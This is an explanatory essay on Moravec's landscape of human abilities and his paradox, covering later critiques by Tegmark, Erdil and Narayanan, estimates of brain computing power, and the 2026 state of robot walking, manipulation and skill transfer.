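# Moravec's landscape of human abilities and the problem of joining separate skills into one system

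## What is Moravec's landscape, and what does it leave out?

The landscape of human competence is a picture of how computers overtake people at one skill after another. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published it in 1998. Human abilities are the terrain, with lowlands, foothills and peaks, and the performance of computers is water that slowly rises over it. Later writers, among them the physicist Max Tegmark, used the picture to discuss which kinds of work machines will do next and whether any abilities will stay beyond them. The picture treats skills one at a time, but someone cooking dinner has to see, handle, remember, plan and talk, often in the same minute. A machine with a separate program for each of these abilities would still need a way to use them together.

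### The passage of 1998

Moravec introduces the landscape near the end of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) by contrasting computers with people. A computer is a universal machine that can run any program that fits in its memory, so its potential "extends uniformly over a boundless expanse of tasks". Human potential is uneven, strong in areas that long mattered for survival and weak in those remote from it.

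Moravec draws this unevenness as a landscape. The lowlands have labels such as "arithmetic" and "rote memorization", the foothills include "theorem proving" and "chess playing", and the high peaks are "locomotion", "hand-eye coordination" and "social interaction". Everybody lives on the peaks. Reaching the lower ground takes great effort, and only a few people work each patch of it. Height therefore measures how good people are at something, not how hard they find it. Chess feels difficult and walking feels effortless, but chess lies lower because people are much better at walking.

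The water began to cover the lowlands about half a century before Moravec wrote, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. A year earlier, a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks at Argonne National Laboratory and found a proof that mathematicians had sought for sixty years.

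Moravec then predicts that, at the current rate, the water will cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048. Once the highest peaks are covered, he expects machines that can "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject", making the presence of minds in machines self-evident. His magazine article *Rise of the Robots* similarly predicts that robot brains will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He expected cheap computers with enough raw power in the 2020s, so his forecast allows about twenty years to develop everything besides hardware.

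### The paradox is an older and smaller claim

Moravec wrote the sentence now called Moravec's paradox in his book *Mind Children* (1988), ten years before the landscape. As Mitchell quotes it in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), it is comparatively easy to bring computers up to an adult's standard at checkers or in intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes a longer extract. Moravec thought that some creators of successful reasoning programs in the early 1970s suspected that robotics did badly because of the intellects it attracted, but he argued that the work itself was harder.

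Moravec was thinking of a disappointment he described in *The Universal Robot* (1991). When laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, reasoning programs already performed at roughly the level of first-year college students. But even the best programs for controlling an arm could need hours to locate a handful of blocks and lift them off a tabletop, and often they didn't manage it at all.

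The paradox contrasts two kinds of task. It gives no dates and no ranking within either kind, and "difficult or impossible" leaves open whether machines will ever manage the hard ones. The landscape predicts the order in which machines will master tasks. It puts many tasks on one scale, and a single rising water level reaches them in turn until all are submerged. The landscape can therefore be wrong in ways the paradox cannot. If machines had become good conversation partners while still losing at chess, the landscape would have been wrong, because it puts conversation on a peak and chess in the foothills. The paradox would have been unaffected, because it concerns perception and mobility.

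### Tegmark's redrawing

Tegmark drew the landscape as an illustration for his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Thompson's page *AI: The Great Flood* (2023) reproduces the caption, in which elevation represents how difficult a task is for computers and sea level represents what computers can do. Tegmark defines height slightly more precisely in his talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, as how hard it is for AI to do a task at human level.

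Moravec's landscape sets the heights before any computer arrives, so anyone can check his forecast that machines will take longest to master what people do best. If height instead means difficulty for computers, whatever machines master late counts as high by definition, and no order of progress could contradict the map. The map is then informative only if somebody estimates the heights beforehand by other means. What people find hard is a poor guide, because difficulty for humans correlates at best weakly with difficulty for AI, as Erdil notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

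Tegmark's version does avoid a weakness in the original. Moravec argues that computers have uniform *potential*, but he depicts their *performance* as water, which is equally high everywhere. His own article shows that performance can be uneven. He estimated that Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) when it played chess, but only about a thousand MIPS at anything else. Tegmark can represent such unevenness in the terrain and keep the water flat.

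Tegmark also adds a critical water level, at which machines become able to design AI. Above that level, machines take over from people the work of improving machines, perhaps far faster, and the remaining land could flood quickly. Tegmark likes to think of this level as the threshold for "universal intelligence", in a passage Hanson quotes in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias. With enough time and resources, a system past the threshold could make itself able to reach any goal as well as any other intelligent entity. In the talk, Tegmark defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the water flooding everything, meaning that machines match human intelligence at all tasks.

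Hanson doubts that a simple general design can make a system better at everything without first making it better at anything in particular. He points out that human students mostly learn specific skills and are bad at carrying them over to related ones. Even if Tegmark is right, AI design is a way of raising the water. A machine that could design AI might write a new program for each peak, and those programs would be no better connected than the ones people write, unless connecting them was part of the design.

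### Faculties, whole jobs and separate programs

Both maps show tasks or families of tasks, whereas perception, memory, planning and common sense are faculties that many tasks share. (Common sense here means everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes, and the ability to see what matters in an ordinary situation.) Memory appears on Moravec's map only as rote memorization, in the lowlands that machines mastered long ago. The map has no place for remembering that the pan has been on the heat for ten minutes and that this matters now. It has no label for common sense either, although Moravec knew that machines lacked it. He wrote that the AI programs of 1991 had no common sense at all, and that a program for medical diagnosis might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Such a weakness affects performance across the whole landscape,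 which a map of separate tasks cannot show.

A defender of the picture could answer that whole jobs belong on the map too. Cooking dinner in a stranger's kitchen is a task, and "all tasks" must include it. That is fair, but then the map lacks a rule for how high such a job stands. Take charades, which in a line that Mitchell quotes "requires acting skills, linguistic skills, and theory of mind", the last being a grasp of what other people think. Knowing the heights of acting and language does not give the height of charades. If a machine has to play the game with the same abilities that people use, charades stands at least as high as the hardest of them, and the work of joining them may add any amount on top. (The condition matters. A dishwasher cleans plates without any hand-eye coordination.)

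A universal computer can run any program. Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* explains the practical value of this. A general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of a specialised one, but its owner can reprogram it when the task changes instead of replacing it. However, universality does not ensure that two programs on the same computer will work together. They may store information in incompatible forms, or send the same arm in opposite directions. Moravec wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) that "without great care, one computer process can spoil another".

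A fully flooded landscape would mean only that for every task there is some machine that does it, which is a weaker claim than that one machine does every task. The foothills of 1997 were flooded in this weaker sense. Deep Blue could play chess and EQP could prove some theorems, but neither could do the other's job. If someone installed both programs and a thousand more in one cabinet, it could do every task on the list, but a person would have to pick the program. Cooking dinner requires a new choice every few seconds, and the result of each step has to be passed to the next. Moravec's second forecast, about machines that interact on any subject, concerns single machines that make such choices themselves, so it does not follow from his first.

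Moravec's plan for joining the skills is in his writing on robots, not in the landscape. *The Universal Robot* lays out four generations of robots, one per decade. The robots of 2000 to 2010 would follow fixed sequences of steps and need new software for every application. The next generation would choose among alternative steps using numerical weights, which would fall after a collision and rise after a job done well. In the 2020s, robots would gain a simulator of their surroundings, in which they could rehearse a job before doing it.

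Reasoning comes last in Moravec's plan, in the 2030s, and depends on the simulator. Reasoning programs need small amounts of clean information, and camera data are too bulky and noisy for them. A simulator would give them simple facts to work from, such as that a knife is on the countertop or that the robot is holding a cup. Moravec thought that a robot with both a simulator and a reasoning program would have most human abilities. He kept the same order of generations in 2000. His plan therefore treats joining perception to reasoning as a separate stage of construction, with its own date and component.

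### Terms, in one kitchen

In his 1991 essay, Moravec gives the example of a robot that makes beef Stroganoff in its owner's kitchen. The same robot can illustrate the terms needed to describe the problem of joining skills.

A *skill* is the ability to do one kind of task to a stated standard, such as cutting beef into even strips at the pace of a home cook. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) uses the term "competence" for nearly the same thing, also with a cook as the example. Competence in this sense requires the physical means as well as the knowledge, so a robot with no free hand is not competent to chop, however good its software.

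A *module* is a part of a system that does one job and exchanges information with the rest through an interface. One module might use camera images to compute the knife's position in coordinates that the arm's module can use. The *controller* is the part, or the process, that selects which skill to use next, what information it uses and which goal it serves. If the butter starts to smoke while the robot is still chopping, the controller has to stop the knife and send the arm to the stove.

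*Integration* means making several skills serve one goal within one system, each using what the others produce. When a robot makes dinner, it uses what its camera module found to chop the food, then fries the chopped strips. A robot can have many skills but little integration. Moravec's first-generation machine keeps banging its elbow while it chops, because no part of it reports the collision to the part that selects the arm. The owner must find it another place to work or ask the manufacturer for a fix.

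*Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Practice at cutting beef might help a robot slice mushrooms (positive transfer), make no difference to how it folds towels (zero transfer), or leave it with a grip that crushes tomatoes (negative transfer). *Composition* is combining existing skills to do a task that needs them together. For example, a robot that can chop, fry and stir might use those skills to cook a dish it was never trained to make. A robot might do well at transfer and badly at composition, learning each new cut faster than the last but remaining unable to combine chopping and frying to cook a meal. In 2019, *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* reported that robots had not yet combined learned behaviours into new sequences to solve unfamiliar tasks.

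Many recent attempts at integration depend on two kinds of neural network. A neural network is a program that gets its abilities by adjusting a very large set of numbers to fit examples. One kind, the *language model*, learns to predict text, and today often images and actions too. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions. When the cook asks how to rescue a sauce that has split, the model writes the answer piece by piece, predicting each time what should come next.

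A *vision-language-action model* is a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. For example, given an image of the countertop and the instruction "pick up the knife", it outputs the movements of the arm and gripper.

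## Why would walking and seeing be harder for a machine than chess?

Moravec explained the order of his landscape by the evolution of the brain. He argued in 1991 that human ancestors had depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and that this competition organised large parts of the brain efficiently for those tasks. People tend not to admire these abilities because every person and most animals share them. Rational thought of the kind chess requires is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. The parts of the brain that do it are not well organised, and people are not very good at it "in an absolute sense", though they could not notice this until they had computers to compare themselves with.

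The old abilities also run mostly without attention. A chess player knows that she is thinking hard about her move but not how she picks up the bishop. In *Mind Children*, Moravec calls deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because a much older, usually unconscious knowledge of how to sense and move supports it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes this passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

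Arithmetic is Moravec's extreme case of a skill humans are bad at. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand, reached 707 digits in 1873, and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989, a new computer being tested produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated that the brain struggles to process one digit a second with tens of billions of neurons, but would outcompute early computers a millionfold if it were rewired into arithmetic circuits. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that humans in general are bad at chess, even though Magnus Carlsen is much better at it than most.

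How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes. But seeing could still take less work than chess, because the brain might just be well organised for it. To compare the two, Moravec needed a measure of work that applied to both brains and machines, and he based it on the eye.

### The estimate from the retina

The retina is the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball. About a million fibres leave it for the brain, each reporting whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec compared these fibres with robot vision programs, which needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. The retina handles roughly ten images a second, so the sum is:

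1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that gives 100 million MIPS for the whole of human behaviour.

These figures explain why early robots failed. From 1960 to 1990, according to Moravec, the power available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS, a thousandth of what one retina does. A single image filled the memory of such a computer, and serious analysis of it took hours. Chess was an exception, because its prestige attracted companies with large machines. Moravec estimated Deep Blue's power at 3 million MIPS by multiplying the 200 million positions it examined each second by the roughly 16,000 instructions that ordinary chess programs used per position. AI and robotics programs of 1998 typically had 500 MIPS. Part of chess's lead over robotics therefore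 came from the money spent on its computers.

Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the human brain. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS was about 1/30 of that. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of 1/30, in which case the estimate was consistent with their near-even match.

Several of these steps are weak. The weakest is the multiplication by 100,000, which Moravec himself called "a risky extrapolation" in 2000. In 1991 he started from the same billion computations per second for the retina and arrived at 10 million MIPS for the brain, ten times less. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of by volume, using his own counts of 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, gives a factor of only 1,000 and a total of 1 million MIPS, a third of Deep Blue's computing power. Carlsmith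 (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives less weight to such estimates, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody is sure how much computation would fully replicate even the retina.

The check from chess is very weak, because nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the power, an efficiency of 1/300 would have sounded just as plausible. A better program does need far less power. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes an experiment from 2019 and 2020 in which Stockfish 8, a free chess program, played thousands of games with limits on how many positions it could search. It calculates that Stockfish would play at Kasparov's level on 68 MIPS, which is the power of a 1994 desktop computer and about 44,000 times less than Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. The experiment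 did allow the program more memory than such a computer normally had.

This invalidates the 1/30 figure but supports the claim Moravec most wanted to make. If 68 MIPS is enough to match Kasparov and matching a retina takes 1,000, then the first stage of seeing takes about fifteen times as much computation as world-class chess. The comparison is a little unfair because it compares a chess program tuned over decades with vision code from the 1990s.

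Erdil made his own estimate of the brain's computing power by counting synapses, the connections between neurons. There are about 100 trillion, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and he counts each firing as about one arithmetic operation. This gives between 1e14 and 1e16 operations a second (1e14 is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros). Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 1e14 instructions a second, at the bottom of that range. Carlsmith finds anything from 1e13 to 1e17 plausible, and thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 is enough. Because these ranges are so wide, and instructions and arithmetic operations are different units, the agreement shows only that Moravec's figure was not wildly wrong.

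Erdil adds that a single H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI, has similar raw processing power to a brain. The shortage of processing power that severely limited the robots of 1975 is therefore over, and it can no longer explain by itself why some skills lag behind others. Moravec's total also covers only the processing power needed to run a brain's worth of software. Producing that software takes computation too, which for a neural network means training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 1e10 operations to classify a picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times more.

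### Erdil's refinement

In December 2024 Erdil accepted the evolutionary argument but found it incomplete, because a skill's age alone can't explain how hard it is for a machine. Basic communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

He therefore requires two conditions together. The skill must be old, so that natural selection had time to improve it, and doing it better must have brought a large advantage in survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both. Communication was old but under little pressure, because an animal gains little by communicating well among others that do it badly. General reasoning of the kind that separates people from chimpanzees may be valuable, but it is too recent. (Erdil concedes a further assumption, that there were better designs left for evolution to find.)

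Evolution can't have passed on the finished skill, because the human genome is too small to store it. A neural network's weights are the numbers it adjusts as it learns. At one byte per synapse, the brain's weights would fill 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the whole human genome at about 400 megabytes; two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs would make it nearer 750. Either way, the genome is more than a hundred thousand times too small. It has room for the layout of the brain, a way of learning and some instincts, and each person has to acquire the rest within a lifetime. Moravec noticed the same mismatch in 1998, writing that an insect's genome can specify every connection of its hundred thousand neurons, but a human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons.

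The genome argument implies that very little detailed knowledge can be stored in the sensory and motor parts of the brain, where Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that a billion years of experience is encoded. A one-year-old has learned to see, using eyes and a learning method that improved over a very long period of evolution. A machine with a worse method might still learn to see if it had much more data, and data is Erdil's second predictor. He expects early automation where evolution has done little and where a machine can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. Language is recent and text is plentiful, so fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots.

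Erdil also explains that the pattern surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the average. Heavy evolutionary selection narrows that gap. One mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another, but metabolic efficiency doesn't vary that much between people. Walking looks easy because nearly everybody is about equally good at it. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the larger the gap between the median person and the best, at equal training time, the sooner machines should take over the task. He expects research mathematics, programming, digital art and much of management to be automated early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be automated late.

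Low variation in how well people perform a skill is an imperfect sign that the skill will be hard for a machine. People also perform about equally well at easy tasks, such as telling whether a lamp is on, and machines have no trouble with those. Low variation can mean either that evolution has perfected a skill or that there was never much to perfect.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied the theory to more than 19,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Three language models scored each task on how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much of the know-how is hard to put into words, and how far the brain's methods outperform those of neural networks. Management, science and engineering came out as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least, much as Erdil had predicted.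 Because no machine attempted any of the tasks, the scores show only what the theory implies for the labour market when language models apply it, not whether the theory is true. Three older indices from before the era of language models ranked occupations quite differently.

### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan thinks that the paradox is neither true nor useful. His target is the popular version, that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and the reverse. Nobody has tested it, he writes, though many researchers repeat it as fact. (*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) still describes it as something AI "currently suffers", and puts socialising and recognising emotions on the hard side.) A test would take a sample of tasks and compare their difficulty for people and for machines. There are four possible combinations:

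| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | searching the web | predicting hit songs or share prices |

Researchers discuss soccer because people show that it can be done, and web search because it is so useful. They don't discuss the brightness of images, which is too simple, or hit songs, on which there has been essentially no progress. The tasks they discuss therefore fit the paradox, whether or not the full set of tasks does.

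A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 easy for both people and machines, 100 hard for both, 100 easy only for people, and 100 easy only for machines. When half the tasks are easy for people and half are easy for machines, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty equals the share of tasks on which people and machines match, minus the share on which they differ. Here that is 200/400 − 200/400, or 0. Now suppose researchers overlook 95 of the tasks that are easy for both and 95 of those that are hard for both. Of the 210 tasks left, people and machines match on 10 and differ on 200. The correlation is now 10/210 − 200/210, or about −0.9, so the paradox seems to hold almost perfectly even though there is no correlation across all 400 tasks.

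Nobody knows the real counts, and it isn't clear what to count as a single task, since recognising cats and recognising dogs could be one task or two. But the example shows that a collection of striking cases can't establish the popular version.

Moravec's defenders can answer much of this criticism. His 1988 sentence about checkers and one-year-olds made no claim about all tasks, so showing that a sample of all tasks is biased doesn't refute it. A correlation of 0 is also compatible with the weak link that Erdil sees between human and machine difficulty. Even the full set of 400 tasks includes 100 that people do easily and machines do badly. Those need an explanation, and the evolutionary argument tries to give one. But the defenders do have to stop using the paradox, as many people do, to predict that machines will soon do a job because people find it hard.

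Narayanan's other, more fundamental objection is that reasoning isn't easy for machines. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec, such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks, succeeded only in closed domains, where the rules are complete and known in advance. They broke down on real problems. Reasoning in open-ended settings needs common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves list among the things that are hard for machines. Narayanan also suspects that "abstract" reasoning may not exist as a separate skill that a machine could learn without the rest.

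Moravec had already conceded part of this in 1991, when he wrote that computers matched people only in "very narrow areas of rational thought". He classed common-sense knowledge and intuitive problem solving as hard, along with perception, at which he judged the computers of the day a million times less capable than people. This keeps his position consistent, but it means "reasoning is easy" is true only of reasoning without common sense, such as chess and theorem proving. That is nearly the same as Narayanan's contrast between closed and open domains. Narayanan also claimed that AI able to replace human experts in law or scientific research was still "very much unsolved". He made that judgement in January 2026, and it is the part of his case most vulnerable to later developments.

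### Rival predictors

If machines succeed at chess because its setting is closed, we may not need evolution to explain why walking and seeing are harder. Four other factors might predict what is hard for machines: how much training data exists, whether a program can check answers automatically, how much error users will tolerate, and whether the setting is closed or open. For many tasks, all four give the same predictions as Moravec's evolutionary explanation, so the informative cases are those where the predictions differ.

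Computer vision is the best-known case. Sight is ancient and was under intense selection, so the evolutionary argument implies that it should be among the last skills machines acquire. Yet around 2012 programs became much better at recognising objects in photographs. As Narayanan points out, the ideas behind their neural networks dated largely from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. The new step was to use graphics chips, which do many calculations at once, to train such networks on large collections of labelled photographs. The evolutionary age of sight was effectively the same in 2012 as in 1988, so nobody could have used it to predict when the breakthrough would come. A defender may say that the argument predicts only the order in which machines acquire skills, and that they did recognise cats some sixty years after they could multiply. That's true, and the episode supports Moravec's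 emphasis on computing power fairly well. But photographs can show anything, so the success of computer vision also counts against the idea that machines succeed only in closed settings. Data and computing power explain this case best.

Either plentiful data or easy automatic checking can be enough for a machine to learn a skill. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games against itself. It needed no human games, because the rules determine who has won and the program could produce its own examples. Chatbots learned fluent English from an enormous stock of text, without any rule that marks a paragraph as right or wrong. Checking may also separate mathematics from law, which Erdil's evolutionary argument would place close together because both are recent and people vary widely in both. Software can verify a formal proof, but no program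 can write a million legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on which are good. If checking matters, machines should master mathematics well before law.

Factory robots help distinguish the effect of a closed setting from that of evolution. By 1991 robots were already spot welding and spray painting cars. These jobs require skilled movement, which evolution has refined for as long as any other, but the robots didn't need to perceive and adapt because the factory put every car in the same place. Engineers had to make that setting closed, however, so whether a setting is closed is most useful as a predictor to someone who already knows how far a job can be rearranged to suit the machine.

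Tolerance for error matters most when a demonstration has to become a product. Moravec reports that robot vehicles drove themselves across entire countries in the 1990s, mostly unaided. Waymo, the self-driving car company, began testing on public roads more than fifteen years before Narayanan wrote, but self-driving cars have only recently become common enough for people to want them banned. Driving mostly unaided is acceptable in an experiment but not in traffic. This difference explains the delay better than the evolutionary age of driving, which was the same at both dates. A theorem prover can fail for five weeks and still be useful if it then succeeds once, but Moravec learned from companies that sold robots to factories and warehouses that their customers needed much greater reliability. They rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs, and wanted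 at least six months between missteps. For a robot that looks around once a second, day and night, that is about 16 million glimpses without a serious mistake.

A robot that tidies a stranger's house faces all these obstacles. The movements are evolutionarily old, there is little data, no program can readily judge whether the room is tidy, the setting is open, and the owner won't accept breakages. The difficulty of tidying therefore doesn't favor Moravec's explanation over the others. Walking is more informative because it is as old as tidying and, on the evolutionary argument, about as hard, but much easier to check. A simulator can detect a fall as easily as a chess program detects checkmate, and a robot can fall in simulation millions of times without harm. If automatic checking matters more than evolutionary age, machines should learn to walk before they can tidy a room.

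## Which of Moravec's hard abilities can machines manage in 2026?

Machines learned to walk before they could tidy a room, largely through trial and error in simulation. In 2015, the world's most advanced humanoid robots met at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. Humanoids of that period fell constantly, and engineers coordinated each of their movements with hand-written equations. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) describes how engineers have since switched to training a neural network on countless simulated runs until it can balance and steer the whole body. Boston Dynamics' current Atlas humanoid can breakdance.

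This order supports automatic checking as a predictor, but simulation wasn't enough on its own. Sangbae Kim, a roboticist at MIT, told the magazine that people had tried the same learning method before, but that robots with conventional motors broke when they made mistakes in the real world. His own electric motors, which give a little under impact, have become cheaper and easier to get over the past decade. Walking therefore required a tougher body as well as a way of learning. Neither the evolutionary argument nor its four rivals would have led us to expect this.

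### Locomotion

Getting from one place to another is already a business for machines. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a February report for the research institute Epoch AI, rated fourteen robot tasks on five levels of readiness:

- *Early research stage*: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- *Significant limits in lab*: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
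- *Validated in lab*: robots can do most of the task in controlled conditions with reasonable reliability.
- *Pilot deployment*: robots do real work, within a limited area or scope.
- *Production deployment*: robots do the work commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

All three navigation tasks reached one of the top two levels, compared with only one of the eleven industrial and household tasks. Wheeled robots deliver restaurant food to paying customers in parts of Japan, though they occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road. Four-legged robots make these deliveries in the UK. Underwater vehicles inspect pipes and the seabed without a pilot, in one case down to 300 metres. Self-driving taxis, which Rivière and Denain did not rate, are also spreading widely.

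They attribute the gap mainly to tolerance for error. A robot that crosses a room 10 centimetres off its path does no harm, but a hand 10 centimetres off misses the glass. Crossing a room also involves no contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to reality.

Most of these machines get around without the abilities Moravec put on his peak. A wheeled delivery robot needs no sense of balance, and it struggles on rough or sloping ground that a child could run across. Two-legged walking is a less mature technology. In March 2026 Quanta asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, whether their flagship humanoids could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," Hurst said, and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved either.

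Later demonstrations look better than that. In November 2026, *Chinese-made humanoid robot moves up and down stairs with ease* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, showed an AgiBot humanoid climbing and descending stairs. Twelve days later, Xinhua's *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026) reported that another model, the A3 Ultra, also squeezes sideways through narrow gaps and adjusts its movements as it goes. Neither item gives the number of attempts or falls. Hurst and Kuindersma were answering a question about *all* stairs, which a video of some stairs can't resolve.

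### Hand-eye coordination

Doors and stairs are difficult for robots partly because they exert force on the robot. Most learned robot controllers move a hand or foot from one position to the next and regulate force only indirectly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares this to moving a chair with a car. A driver who goes slowly can control where the chair ends up by controlling the car's position, but at higher speeds the forces start to matter. For the same reason, Atlas moves very slowly while grasping car parts, although it moves gracefully when it touches only the floor.

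Robots can handle objects commercially where a company can arrange the setting around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks goods from warehouse shelving and stows them at close to human speed, adapting its grip to a book or a bag of sweets. Rivière and Denain gave this kind of picking their top rating and put its reliability above 99%, possibly at 99.9%, but that figure comes from interviews with roboticists rather than published counts. Vulcan works in a zone without people and calls for a person in the rare cases when it can't handle an item.

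Laundry folding is rated "validated in lab", one level below a pilot. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. At 95% per garment, a robot has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of folding twenty T-shirts without a failure. DYNA Robotics has higher success rates with simpler items. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. In three months of commercial work it folded over 200,000 towels, of which 99% passed the quality check. No company has yet sold a robot that folds the whole range of ordinary clothes.

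Robots fold towels better than they turn keys, even though cloth is difficult to handle. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that cloth has no fixed shape to memorise and no single correct place to grip. But the roboticist Benjie Holson argued in IEEE Spectrum that basic folding is in a "sweet spot" for present techniques, and that success at it doesn't mean they can do everything. These techniques use cameras and a simple gripper, without a sense of touch, and are only moderately precise. That is precise enough for folding because a towel can be a centimetre out of line, an error that would keep a key from entering a lock.

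Epoch's report rates both kinds of precise insertion, small objects and cables, as only "significant limits in lab". Physical Intelligence's robot has used a key to open a lockbox and a door, but it took about five times as long as a person. One research group achieved 100% success with four types of cable connector, but each insertion took 27 seconds and the connectors were rigid. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots can plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. This is impressive if true, because flexible cables twist and sag. But all these sockets are easy to reach, and nobody has tried Epoch's task, which is to connect three types of cable inside a cramped computer case and have the computer start.

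### Why transfer is the bottleneck

Rivière and Denain think the main problem is transfer to new objects and places. Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its training was specific to those locks. Such a robot can make a difficult movement but has few uses, because a locksmith or a cleaner meets a different lock every day. If the lock never changes, a purpose-built machine that cannot learn will outperform it. Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller problem. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work twenty hours a day and do chores such as laundry while people are out.

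A robot has less need to transfer its skills to new situations when its operator controls its surroundings. BMW used a Figure humanoid for ten months at its plant in South Carolina, where it placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's wireless network, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A household can't control its surroundings this way, because people buy new pans and move the furniture, and they won't retrain a robot each time.

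Transferring a skill to new conditions also takes a lot of data. In September 2025 Holson posted fifteen household challenges for humanoids, some of which he expected to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed eleven within about three months. Yet he told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to need ten times as much data.

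Holson's challenges also help test whether robots need to sense force. He had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require it, but Physical Intelligence used only cameras. A wrist camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the network estimates the pressure from that. This is evidence against the view that robots must have touch, although the robot was slow and, by Epoch's account, succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across these tasks. The result is largely consistent with the position of Kuindersma, who accepts that many useful tasks need no force control, but not that a robot can do everything in a home without it.

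### Company results and outside tests since February

Most robot results come from the company or laboratory that built the robot. Outside tests are rare because they take money and labor. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that somebody has to buy the hardware or build a large simulation, and with real robots, put the objects back after every attempt. It also reports that at RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot policies (the trained programs that turn what a robot senses into movements), some teams often left the comparisons unfinished.

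In the most striking company result, from September 2026, Figure tested its humanoid in 30 homes that had played no part in its training. The robots had to fold and put away towels, make beds and tidy living rooms, all tasks they had practised elsewhere. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not first learned from Figure's data on human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody outside the company has reviewed the figures. Still, the test is more informative than a video of one successfully made bed, because it directly measures transfer to new places and reports how often the robots failed.

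*WLA³* (2026) measured a milder kind of transfer on a real robot, again in its developers' own test. They trained a policy on six specific tasks, then tested it with changed object positions, lighting and backgrounds. It succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with about 66% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 with the same task-specific training.

Without such training, the scores are much lower. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) describes an October test of generalist policies, three of them from Physical Intelligence, on object-handling tasks that also require some common sense. No policy exceeded 30% on any task. Policies with quite different designs tended to fail at the same tasks and in the same ways, so the weakness probably isn't due to one company's mistake. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, all four policies, including one from the benchmark's own developers, did worse on average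 when conditions differed from those in training.

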